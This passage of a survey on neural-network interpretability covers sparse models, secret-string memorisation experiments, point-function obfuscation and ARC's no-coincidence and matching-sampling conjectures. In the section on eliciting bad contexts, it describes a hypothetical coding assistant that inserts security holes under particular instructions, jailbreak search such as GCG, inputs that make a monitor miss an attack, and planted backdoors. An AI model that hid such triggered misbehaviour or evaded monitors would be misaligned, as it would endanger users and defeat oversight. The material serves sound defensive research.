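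Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights have smaller circuits and predict better.

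Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, so the factor of 16 compares only the circuits that one heuristic search found. Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, which they chose "for their apparent simplicity", and each took about a day of a researcher's time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports their general conclusion by showing that a substantial share of the remaining weights in sparse models have explanations of their own, which is not true of dense models.

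Two networks can learn from the same data and predict equally well on average, yet differ greatly in how readable they are. This is direct evidence that the encoding affects readability separately from the function. It also suggests that gradient descent doesn't produce the most readable encoding unless forced to. Dense encodings seem to use computation much more efficiently. One possible way around this tradeoff is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between their internal activity. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to predict the other kind of mark.

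### Several explanations for one network

Even in a tiny network, an explanation that passes the usual tests may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

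The researchers first listed every part of the network that could compute XOR by itself, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each part as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity. Each part had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They also tried the opposite approach, starting from two possible algorithms. For each algorithm, they looked for places in the network that behaved like its intermediate steps when they changed the values there. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

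Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

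XOR is an extreme case because it has only four basic inputs, which give researchers few chances to rule out explanations. Modular addition has thousands of inputs, and Zhong and colleagues could tell Clock from Pizza because the two methods produce different scores when the two numbers being added are far apart. Additional tests may eliminate many rival explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

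How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. If the question is which small part of a network is enough for a behaviour, all 85 circuits are correct answers. Two different explanations could also both yield valid proofs of accuracy. But to claim that they have found the algorithm a network uses, rather than one that matches it on the tests, researchers need evidence that excludes the alternatives. They also need such evidence for a safety argument that depends on the absence of some other mechanism.

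### The choice of tasks

Most of these tasks have neat solutions that people already knew. Addition on a circle is textbook mathematics, and the way to find the largest of four numbers is easy to describe. This biases the evidence, because training may be more likely to find an orderly solution when one exists, and researchers are more likely to recognise a solution they already know. Someone who had never learned trigonometry could see only noise in the modular addition network. Researchers probably also publish fewer of their failures. Zhong and colleagues ask whether networks that rediscover familiar algorithms are "the exception or the rule", and a collection of successes isn't enough to tell.

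Gross and colleagues checked their explanation on 151 networks, and McCracken and colleagues varied the architecture, the random starting weights and the modulus. Their results are unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of network, but they still concern tasks with a known structure, so part of the bias remains.

AlgZoo may be biased in the other direction, since ARC published its networks as challenging test cases. Failing to explain one so far doesn't prove it has no short explanation. But finding the second-largest of ten numbers is a very simple task, so difficulty explaining a network that does it is more worrying than difficulty explaining a language model. The 432-weight network is evidence that an easy task and ordinary training aren't enough to make a network easy to explain.

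All of these tasks also follow a short rule, but much of what a language model learns, such as names, dates and telephone numbers, follows no rule. Researchers studying how a model stores these facts therefore can't expect to find a simple algorithm that produces them.

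## Networks that memorise secret strings

A list of random strings is the simplest example of facts that follow no rule. A network that has learned to recognise every string on such a list must contain the list in some form, but someone with only the weights may not be able to recover the list. Safety researchers care about this problem because the list is a stand-in for the inputs that would make an AI system misbehave.

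### Eliciting bad contexts

Suppose a coding assistant writes safe code whenever its developers test it, but would insert a security hole if its instructions differed in some particular way. The developers have the weights and want to find those instructions before they come up in use. Researchers call this problem "eliciting bad contexts", which means starting from a context in which a model behaves well and finding a related one in which it would behave badly.

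Anyone can check a proposed answer by running the model on it, even if finding the answer required reading the weights. This may make the problem easier than the general one of extracting what a model has learned, where there may be no way to check the answer. A solution would also help when one AI system monitors another, because developers could search for inputs that make the monitor miss an attack. The researchers who posed the problem in 2025 knew of no method that worked.

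With enough searching, one can find strange inputs, known as jailbreaks, that make almost any language model produce almost any output. A jailbreak doesn't show that the model would misbehave under normal conditions, and part of the difficulty is defining precisely how it differs from an input that does. A model may also be able to recognise a bad context that it could not produce itself, much as the factoring network recognises a pair of factors.

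A fast method that worked on every network could also factor large numbers, so researchers can only hope for one that works on trained networks. That hope is most reasonable when gradient descent found the weights without help from an adversary, the behaviour occurs only on a small class of inputs, and an ordinary program for the same task would not hide those inputs. A model that misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input starts with 100 zeros fails the third condition. A model that recognises the strings on a list meets it, because the obvious program stores the list.

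A neural network can store a list just as openly. For the 4-bit string 1011, one neuron is enough:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2)

This neuron outputs 1 on 1011 and 0 on the other 15 four-bit strings. Each weight is positive where the secret has a 1 and negative where it has a 0, so a reader can copy the secret from the signs. Adding together 16 such neurons, each with a different secret, gives a network that accepts exactly 16 strings.

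### Sixteen secrets and their near misses

An informal experiment published online in 2026 tested whether gradient descent produces anything this readable. The researchers trained multilayer perceptrons to accept 16 secret bit strings and reject all others. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers and used one of four activations: ReLU, ReLU followed by squaring, and two that multiply weighted sums together.

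They trained the networks in two ways. In balanced training, half of each batch was secrets and the other half was random strings. In near-miss training, half of the examples were random strings and the rest were copies of secrets in which each bit had been flipped with some probability. The network had to accept unchanged copies and reject altered ones.

The researchers checked that the networks had memorised the secrets by running each network on every possible input. In most types of network, no other string scored as high as the lowest-scoring secret, but in the worst cases about five others did.

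They then tried to recover the secrets without using the list. Hill-climbing methods worked best. These methods start with a string, flip one or two bits at a time, and keep a change if it raises the network's score. One version started from random strings and another from strings read off the neurons' weights. Gradient-based methods did worse, including GCG, which researchers often use to find jailbreaks.

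After balanced training, the best method for each type of network recovered at least 9.5 of the 16 secrets on average. After near-miss training, the best method still recovered nearly all the secrets from networks with one hidden layer, but not from deeper networks. It found about four in two-layer ReLU networks and two in three-layer ones. In three-layer networks with squared ReLU neurons, it found an average of 0.5, compared with the roughly 0.3 that testing random strings would have found with the same amount of computation.

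Training on near misses probably makes a secret harder to find by removing the gradual rise in score that hill-climbing follows. In balanced training, the network almost never sees a string that differs from a secret by only a few bits, so it isn't penalised for giving higher scores to closer matches. If the score rose with every matching bit, a search could find a 34-bit secret by testing each bit once. Near-miss training penalises high scores close to a secret, so an almost correct guess may score no higher than a random one, as with parities. The search might then have to try a large share of the 17 billion possible strings.

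### Training a network to read the weights

The researchers also trained transformers to predict the secrets from the weights. They made thousands of networks with different secrets, trained a transformer on some of them, and tested it on the others. The transformer received each neuron's weights as one item in a sequence and produced a ranked list of guesses.

For 64-bit secrets and three hidden layers, the transformer's first 16 guesses included 1.82 of the 16 secrets on average, and its first 1,024 guesses included 3.28. Reading candidates from the neurons' weights found 1.51, and hill-climbing from those candidates found 1.68. The other search methods found almost none.

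These numbers are small, but 1,024 random guesses would have only about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of including even one secret. The weights therefore reveal something about the list, though much more about some secrets than others. The transformer gave the most exposed secret in each network an enormously higher probability than a blind guess would. It typically gave the best hidden one a probability some tens of times higher than a blind guess would, which hardly helps a search through 2⁶⁴ strings.

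The transformer did much worse on three-layer networks with 34-bit secrets, finding on average fewer than 0.1 of the 16 in 1,024 guesses. It kept improving on the networks it was trained on while getting worse on new ones, which suggests it was memorising examples instead of learning a general method. Shorter secrets should be easier to guess, but these networks were also half as wide and had trained for half as long, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference.

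### Failed searches and hard problems

The experiment matters because nobody tried to hide the secrets. The training method and the data were ordinary, except that the data included near misses. The list of secrets is also short: 16 strings of 64 bits take only 1,024 bits. Sixteen neurons could store the list in a form anyone could read, but gradient descent found weights from which the available tools recovered few or none of the secrets. The difficulty therefore comes from how the trained network encodes the function, since the same function also has a readable encoding.

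The failed searches don't prove that the problem is hard. Each method had a fixed budget, and none was an exact solver of the kind used in verification. A search also counted as successful only if it found one of the 16 secrets. This is a reasonable test if the network accepts almost no other strings, but nobody can check that by running the network on every 64-bit string. A proof of hardness would have to show that every fast method fails as the strings get longer, and these experiments tested only a few methods on tiny networks.

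Nobody has peer-reviewed the experiment, and its description is inconsistent about the length of the strings. It gives the lengths as 34, 48 and 64 bits, but the search budget as about 2% of the computation needed to test all 2²⁸ inputs. With 28-bit strings, random sampling on that budget would find about 0.3 of 16 secrets on average, which matches the reported figure. With 34-bit strings it would find only about 0.005, and a method that found 0.5 would be about a hundred times better than chance. So the claim that the search was hardly better than random sampling holds only if the strings in that part of the experiment had 28 bits.

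It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. The researchers suggest that a method for finding bad contexts in language models would presumably also have to solve this smaller problem. But a method could succeed on language models by exploiting the structure of ordinary text. A trigger such as a mention of a future date belongs to a fairly small set of plausible phrases, while a random 64-bit string has no structure to narrow the search. In this respect the toy problem may be harder than the real one, although its networks are far smaller.

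### Programs that check a secret without revealing it

Cryptographers have studied the same task for programs that people write deliberately. A point function outputs 1 on one input and 0 on all others, as a password check does. Wee (2005) notes in *On Obfuscating Point Functions* that these functions can't be learned exactly from queries. If the secret is random, a tester limited to a polynomial number of queries will almost certainly see only zeros, and so can't tell the function from one that always outputs 0. The same is true of a network with 16 random secrets. If each secret is 64 bits long, a million queries would find one with a probability of about one in a trillion.

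Virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible for programs in general, but point functions were among the first programs for which cryptographers achieved a version of it. Canetti's *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* explains the goal with a newspaper puzzle. Alice wants to print a short string next to her puzzle so that readers can check their solutions, without giving any hints to those who haven't solved it. Ideally, the string would be no more useful than calling the editor, suggesting a solution, and hearing only "right" or "wrong".

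A one-way function's output can reveal half the bits of its input, although the function is infeasible to invert. Even a better fixed function would reveal its own value on the secret. Canetti therefore adds a random choice, so that the same secret can produce many different strings. In *On Strong Simulation and Composable Point Obfuscation*, Bitansky and Canetti give a simple version that publishes r and rˣ, where r is a random element of a suitable group and x is the secret. Anyone can then check a guess z by computing rᶻ and comparing it with rˣ.

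With arithmetic modulo 23 and the secret 7, Alice might pick r = 4 and publish 4 and 8, because 4⁷ leaves a remainder of 8. The guess 5 fails because 4⁵ leaves 12. If she picked r = 9 instead, she would publish 9 and 4. With numbers this small, anyone can try every guess. In a large enough group, and under a strong variant of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, a fast algorithm can use the published pair only to check guesses.

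A simpler method works if the secret x is uniformly random. Hofheinz, Malone-Lee and Stam, in *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes*, store only Π(x), where Π is a one-way permutation, a one-way function that rearranges all strings of a given length. The program applies Π to its input and compares the result with the stored value. The stored value may reveal parts of x, but finding all of x would require inverting Π. The method also works for several secrets at once, so someone could hide 16 random strings by storing the value of Π for each.

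Wee's construction works for every secret, not just random ones, but it requires a permutation that no polynomial-size circuit can invert on more than a polynomial number of inputs. Wee reports no strong intuition about whether such a permutation exists, but proves that obfuscators that publish their random choices require an assumption of this kind.

Hiding several related secrets is harder. A reader who finds one of them might use it to guess the others, as when someone's passwords differ only in the last digit. Bitansky and Canetti prove that their method still gives the full virtual black-box guarantee for any fixed number of secrets. If the number grows with the length of the strings, they prove only the weaker guarantee that the reader learns no more than someone who can make a limited number of queries but has unlimited time to compute.

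The guarantees for Canetti's and Wee's methods cover only yes-or-no facts about the secret. Wee proves that if a guarantee must cover every possible secret and any output the reader might produce, only functions that are exactly learnable from queries can be obfuscated. Point functions fail that test because the reader can output the obfuscated program itself, while a tester with only queries could not produce a working program that accepts the secret. Hofheinz and colleagues allow the reader any output, but they avoid this limit partly by requiring security only for a randomly chosen secret.

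Since a network can imitate any circuit, some networks accept 16 long random strings that, under these assumptions, no fast algorithm can recover by reading the weights. Other networks compute the same function but encode the strings openly in the signs of their weights. So neither the function's short description nor its failure to be learnable from queries determines whether the strings can be recovered from the weights. Nobody has shown that gradient descent produces networks like the cryptographic ones, and the partial success of the weight-reading transformer suggests that the strings in the trained 64-bit networks are easier to recover.

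### What the trainer has and the reader lacks

Gradient descent found the secrets because the training data contained them, with labels. It could not have found them by querying a checker, any more than an outsider could. A function can therefore be easy for the trainer to learn but infeasible for an outsider, because the two get their examples from different sources. A copy trained on random inputs labelled by the finished network would only learn to reject everything, as with the factoring network.

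Finding a secret in advance is hard, but recognising one when it arrives is easy because any accepted input is suspicious, as with the password check in the trigger game.

A developer who kept the training data could recover the 16 strings by running the network on that data and noting which inputs it accepts. An outsider with only the weights, such as someone auditing a published model, cannot do this. But the data may not be enough for the developer either, because a language model could misbehave in contexts that never appeared in training. For this reason, a proposed follow-up to the experiment would give a weight-reading model the secrets along with the weights and have it identify which other inputs the network would accept. This would test whether the training record helps to predict how a network generalises.

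A reader with an earlier version of the model has part of that record. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied language models given extra training on a narrow subject. They found that this training leaves strong biases in the model's internal activity, which simple tools can use to identify the subject. Training can therefore leave readable traces even in large models. This doesn't conflict with the failed searches, because identifying a subject is much easier than recovering an exact string.

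Sometimes it would be enough to know how likely a model is to misbehave, without finding the input that triggers it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines this problem as estimating the probability that an input from a stated distribution produces a given kind of output. Testing n random inputs gives little information about probabilities far below 1/n, because the behaviour will almost never appear. If there are 16 secrets among all 64-bit strings, the probability that a random string is a secret is about 10⁻¹⁸. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are already too small for ordinary sampling, and breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. From an accurate estimate, a developer could learn that a model accepts something dangerous without learning the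 secret itself.

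## Random circuits and the no-coincidence conjecture

Anyone who knows an input that makes a network misbehave can prove it by running the network on that input. Proving that no such input exists is much harder. A network with 64 input bits has about 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and few complexity theorists expect there to always be a proof much shorter than checking them all. Researchers at ARC hope for something weaker than a proof. If a circuit never produces a kind of output that a random circuit would almost certainly produce on some input, they expect its structure to explain why.

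### Coincidences with reasons

The idea comes from pure mathematics. *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) discusses the belief that π is normal, meaning that every sequence of digits appears in it as often as in a random sequence. Nobody has even ruled out that all the digits of π are 0 or 1 from some point on. But Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias within the first million digits. The 62.8 trillion digits he cites show no pattern.

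Some apparent coincidences turn out to have reasons. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925, which is almost a whole number. Number theorists can write it as a sum that begins 640,320³ + 744 and continues with extremely small terms.

The general idea, which Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, is that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics happens for a reason, though the reason need not be a proof. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 Alignment Research Center post by Eric Neyman, gives the example of primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, which are in a certain sense more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a convincing informal explanation for this pattern, but they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

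Gowers limits the principle to "natural" statements, and mathematicians decide what is natural partly by taste. Neyman's post presents a conjecture about circuits that uses counting instead of taste.

### The conjecture

A circuit is reversible if each of its gates turns different inputs into different outputs, so that the circuit's output determines its input. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives C and a string π, the certificate, and meets two conditions:

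- For every circuit C with property P, V accepts C together with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

Neyman suggests sampling a random circuit with n² layers of n gates each. In each layer, the 3n wires go to the gates at random, three to a gate, and each gate applies one of the 40,320 permutations of the eight 3-bit strings.

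There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random rearrangement of the 3n-bit strings, each of these inputs would have about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. We would then expect about 2ⁿ such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be roughly e^(−2ⁿ), which is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ for n = 20. There are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of that size, so we shouldn't expect even one of them to have the property by chance.

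Some circuits have property P. For example, if the first layer flips every bit and the later layers do nothing, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. A random circuit with n = 20 takes this form with a probability of about 10⁻³⁷⁰⁰⁰, which is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. Circuits with property P therefore seem to have it because of their structure, and the conjecture is that a short certificate can always describe enough of that structure for V to accept.

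ARC chose property P after simpler ones failed. Its first version used ordinary circuits with one output bit and the property of always outputting 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant function, so that property wasn't surprising. Reversible gates avoid this problem because different inputs must give different outputs. In the first version, a verifier could also ignore the certificate and run the circuit on a few inputs. This doesn't work for property P, because testing a few inputs would almost never reveal an exception.

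### Why 99% and not 100%

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, because any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit can be converted into a reversible circuit that has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. The reversible circuit receives three n-bit strings x, y and z. It leaves z unchanged if D(x) is 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) is 0.

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, its certificates would prove that formulas have no solution. Such certificates could exist for every unsolvable formula only if NP equals coNP, which ARC, like most complexity theorists, thinks is false.

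V has to reject only 99% of random circuits, so it can accept a circuit just because it has a feature that random circuits rarely have. The circuits built from D always copy z or flip it, which random circuits practically never do. V can therefore accept all of them without determining whether D ever outputs 1.

Another example in Neyman's post is a circuit that passes its first n bits through unchanged and otherwise has no visible structure. Only 2ⁿ cases then matter instead of 2²ⁿ, so we expect about one exception, and the property holds with probability about 37%. V has to accept the circuits that have the property, and probably has to accept the rest too. An accepted certificate therefore shows only that the property might hold, so a developer could not treat it as a guarantee that a system never produces a dangerous output.

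### Random neural networks

Aaronson describes a version for neural networks. The network receives 2n bits and outputs n numbers, and an all-negative output stands for a catastrophe. The problem is to distinguish a network with random weights from one that outputs at least one positive number for every input.

For n = 10, the network has 1,048,576 possible inputs. If each of the ten output numbers is negative half the time, independently of the others, an input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of an all-negative output, so we would expect about 1,024 such inputs. If the outputs for different inputs were also independent, the chance of finding none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

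In many random networks, the outputs for different inputs are far from independent. In the extreme case, a network gives the same output for every input. That output is all-negative with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the supposed coincidence, that no input gives an all-negative output, would happen 99.9% of the time.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, work out which activation functions avoid this problem. They calculate how strongly a neuron's values on two different inputs are correlated when the weights are random. In a very wide network, the correlation in one layer determines the correlation in the next. With ReLU neurons, by their formula, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers and approaches 1. If 1/√(2π), about 0.4, is subtracted from the output of every ReLU,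 the correlation instead falls from 0.5 to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 and approaches 0.

The difference comes from the activation function's average output. Suppose a neuron's values on two inputs are uncorrelated before the activation function σ. In the next layer their correlation is

(average of σ)² / (average of σ²)

where both averages are over a standard normal distribution. For ReLU this is 1/π, or about 0.32, so even unrelated inputs start to look alike. It is zero only if the average of σ is zero. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlations shrink exponentially with depth if σ is nonlinear and has an average of zero, and otherwise settle at a positive value. The function tanh meets this criterion, while ReLU and its smooth relative GeLU meet it only after a shift. The result also requires weights scaled to keep signals from growing or fading, and inputs that are not multiples of one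 another.

Finite width adds errors of roughly 1/width. The width has to grow exponentially with depth for these errors to be as small as the remaining correlations. The derivation also relies on an existing approximation that drops even smaller terms and assumes they stay small.

Even then, the outputs are less independent than the e⁻¹⁰²⁴ estimate requires. If every pair of outputs were independent but larger groups were not, Chebyshev's inequality would guarantee only that the chance that no output is all negative is at most about 1 in 1,000. The property would still be rare but could easily occur by luck. In these networks, the remaining dependence shrinks only polynomially with size. Gay and colleagues proved in 2025 that it shrinks exponentially for random reversible circuits, which Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge as an advantage of the original version.

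Their conjecture for tanh networks also needs a correction. The networks have n input bits and n outputs, so on average only one input would give an all-negative output, and about 37% of random networks would have no such input. No verifier could accept all of that 37% and still reject 99% of random networks. Aaronson's version, with 2n input bits, doesn't have this problem.

The zero-mean criterion also selects networks unlike most useful ones. Dunbar and Aaronson cite research suggesting that random ReLU networks are biased towards simple functions and random tanh networks towards complex ones. Mingard and colleagues found that weakening the bias towards simple functions made trained networks generalise worse. The random networks that suit the conjecture behave like random functions, and training on structured data is unlikely to produce such functions.

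### Arguments about the conjecture

Some experiments favour the conjecture. Neyman reports that ARC sampled small random reversible circuits with property P, and that it was immediately evident why each one had the property. But small circuits have little room for complicated reasons, so the result may not extend to large ones.

ARC also proved a similar principle about triangles in random graphs, described in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. If there are three groups of 10,000 people, and any two people from different groups know each other with a probability of 1%, we would expect about a million triangles of mutual acquaintances, give or take a few thousand. A count far above ten million would be outrageous, and a certificate could then convince a verifier that doesn't have time to count the triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended this to polygons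 and to permanents. The permanent of a square matrix is found by choosing one entry from each row, all from different columns, multiplying them together, and adding up the products for every possible choice. Computing it is #P-hard in general. ARC considers these settings too simple for us to learn much about circuits from them.

Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture. He suspects that networks with such an unlikely property may usually have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". ARC's researchers acknowledge in the same discussion that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

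One critic there objects that most true statements have no short explanation, as when an arbitrary program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps. Hilton, who also worked on the trigger game, replies that such facts aren't outrageous coincidences. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance, about ten should occur by luck. Property P, by contrast, is so unlikely that luck shouldn't produce it in any large circuit. This explains why a circuit with the property must be unusual, but not why its unusual feature could be described briefly enough for a fast algorithm to check, which is the part Aaronson doubts.

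It is also difficult to find a counterexample. Suppose someone described an infinite family of circuits and proved that all of them have property P. That proof, with a note on where a given circuit belongs in the family, could serve as the certificate, so the family would not be a counterexample. Neyman replies that a refutation could still be indirect. It could show that every possible verifier fails on some circuit, without identifying that circuit. *Refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes, tries to refute variants that allow any distribution over circuits that a fast algorithm can sample from. A later edit marks these attempts "don't count". *Refuting NCP* predicts that the principle holds for roughly compressible systems but not in general.

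The choice of distribution can also make the conjecture trivial. A Toffoli gate flips its third bit only if the first two are both 1, so a circuit made only of these gates maps the all-zeros input to the all-zeros output. Such a circuit never has property P, so a verifier that rejects everything would meet both conditions. Neyman's distribution avoids this by allowing every reversible gate on three bits.

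*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, the 99% figure could be raised as close to 100% as desired for circuits without property P. A false alarm is a circuit that V accepts although it lacks property P. The method translates each circuit C into a second circuit that lacks the property exactly when C is a false alarm. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both circuits. Every circuit with property P still passes, and the additional assumption ensures that each round removes a fixed share of the false alarms. If that share were 10%, reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would take 22 rounds. The running time may grow exponentially as the allowed error shrinks, so the method doesn't reach 100%.

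According to the post that gives this result, refuting the conjecture would prove that NP differs from coNP and therefore that P differs from NP, which is a famous open problem in computer science. Proving the conjecture may be just as hard. UK AISI lists a proof as an open problem, but ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because those axioms could not rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. ARC considers it more realistic to find a particular verifier that seems to work.

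### Networks selected by training

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network is itself surprising, since its error is far lower than that of a network with random weights. If every surprising mathematical structure has a reason, the weights should contain a reason for this low error. ARC's best guess is that the explanation, which need not be a short rule, would be a model of the network's internal activity, including memorised facts such as "Obama" usually following "Barack".

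The conjecture is about properties that must hold on every input, whereas a network's low error is an average that anyone can measure by running it. A commenter on Neyman's post proposed a version in which the surprising property is a transformer's low average error on text. The certificate could then be a list of sample texts on which the transformer does well, which would explain nothing about its weights.

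A proof of ARC's conjecture might have little bearing on trained networks, even if it covered neural networks as well as circuits. The verifier has to reject only random networks, and trained weights differ visibly from random ones in many ways. The verifier could use these differences to accept every trained network, including those that sometimes produce the dangerous output. A useful version would require the verifier to reject most trained networks that lack the property, and stating that version precisely would require describing what training produces.

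ARC writes that if the no-coincidence conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. Dunbar and Aaronson would take a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. But the conjecture requires a certificate for every circuit with property P, so a family of very rare exceptions would refute it.

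For trained networks, it matters more whether typical circuits with an unlikely property have a describable reason for it than whether all such circuits do. Mingard and colleagues found that drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the data gives functions about as complex as those that training finds. ARC's small-circuit experiments select circuits in a similar way, by drawing at random from those with property P. Repeating these experiments on larger circuits would therefore be more informative about trained networks than refuting the conjecture with rare exceptions.

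### A certificate that nobody can find

The conjecture requires only that certificates exist, and cryptography suggests that they can exist even when there is no fast way to find them. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a former critic of ARC's approach, warns that a circuit can have a surprising property for a reason that nobody can guess or check without a secret key.

Suppose someone could plant property P in a circuit and make the result look random to every fast algorithm, much as Goldwasser and colleagues planted backdoors by tampering with a network's random numbers. A reader would have no practical way to discover the property. But the builder could publish the random choices used to plant it, and these would be a valid certificate because a verifier could repeat the construction and check that it gives the same circuit.

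Planted circuits would therefore refute a stronger version of ARC's conjecture that Aaronson mentions, in which a fast algorithm needs no certificate, but not the conjecture itself. They would also show that explanations can exist for a whole class of circuits and still be useless to anyone who has only the circuit.

For its programme, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs explanations that it can find. According to the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's recent work centres on a different idea, the matching sampling principle. Someone who trains a network can record the random starting weights and every later step, which gives them an advantage similar to that of the person who planted the property.

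## Building the explanation during training

The matching sampling principle is about averages, such as a model's probability of causing a catastrophe. If a second AI system labels each of the model's outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, this probability is the average label over some source of inputs. ARC wants to train models to keep this probability low, even on inputs an adversary has searched for, which requires a way to estimate it when catastrophes are too rare for random testing to detect.

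Knowing how the system works can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In ARC's example, the checker outputs 1 only if three conditions hold. Each holds independently on one in a million inputs, so this probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the conditions separately takes only about three million. The calculation fails if the conditions aren't quite independent. If a common cause made all three hold on one in a billion inputs, each condition would hold only slightly more often, but a catastrophe would be a billion times likelier than the estimate.

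### What the principle claims

ARC's statement uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | the network's architecture |
| θ | its weights |
| c | the context, a string of bits that fixes which average to estimate |
| x | the rest of the input, a random string of bits |
| M_θ(c, x) | the network's output, a number |
| π | an explanation of the network with weights θ |
| ε | the tolerance: a smaller ε demands more accuracy and allows more time |
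| G | the estimator, an algorithm that receives θ, π, c and ε |

The principle claims that every architecture M has an estimator G, and that for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that G meets three conditions for every ε above zero:

1. G takes at most a constant factor longer than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. G's error is no larger than sampling would give, on average over random contexts:

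   avg_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − avg_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · avg_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

3. G is mechanistic.

Here avg_c and avg_x are averages over random c and x, and Var_x is the variance of the output over random x. The two limits match what sampling achieves with 1/ε² random inputs. If ε is 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs. A network that outputs 0 and 1 equally often has a variance of 0.25, so at this ε the limit on its typical error is 0.005.

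Without the context, there would be only one number to estimate for each network, and the explanation could contain that number. ARC's first attempt at the principle had this flaw. With a 100-bit context, there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the weights. ARC requires accuracy only for random contexts because a context could encode a program, and an explanation that doesn't depend on the context can't cover every such program.

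ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from a sample. Suppose a network has n input bits, and π suggests only that its average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has learned only about those 100 inputs.

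The principle depends heavily on the word "mechanistic", which is undefined. Ordinary sampling already meets the other two conditions, on average over its random choices, without any explanation. Until someone defines "mechanistic", nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, although researchers can still compare particular algorithms with sampling.

### Why an explanation might be enough

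ARC argues that any gap between a naive estimate and the truth comes either from structure, which the explanation π can describe, or from luck, which the estimator can check. For example, treating the two brackets in the circuit "(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)" as independent gives an average output of 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because both brackets use x₂. This shared input is structure that π can describe.

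In another circuit, only 10 of the 100 input bits may affect the output, which may happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. No structure explains the 49%, but π can identify the ten bits and the estimator can try every combination. If the estimator has time for only 512 combinations, it can assume that half of the rest give 1, which is slightly more accurate than sampling. Because structure helps so little in such cases, ARC's general requirement is only that the estimator do as well as sampling.

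Matching sampling guarantees little about rare events. For an event with a probability below about ε², an estimate of 0 satisfies the error bound. In the example with three conditions, an estimator could answer 0 and still match sampling with any budget up to about 10¹⁸ runs. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

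### Train and explain

The principle covers only whether explanations exist, so ARC has a second version, "train and explain", about finding them. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed stands for all the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the selection of examples. An explaining algorithm E uses the same seed to produce an explanation E(s).

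The claim is that every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for every training algorithm T, there is an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant factor longer than T. G must still be mechanistic and keep to the same time limit, and its error must now be small on average over seeds as well as contexts:

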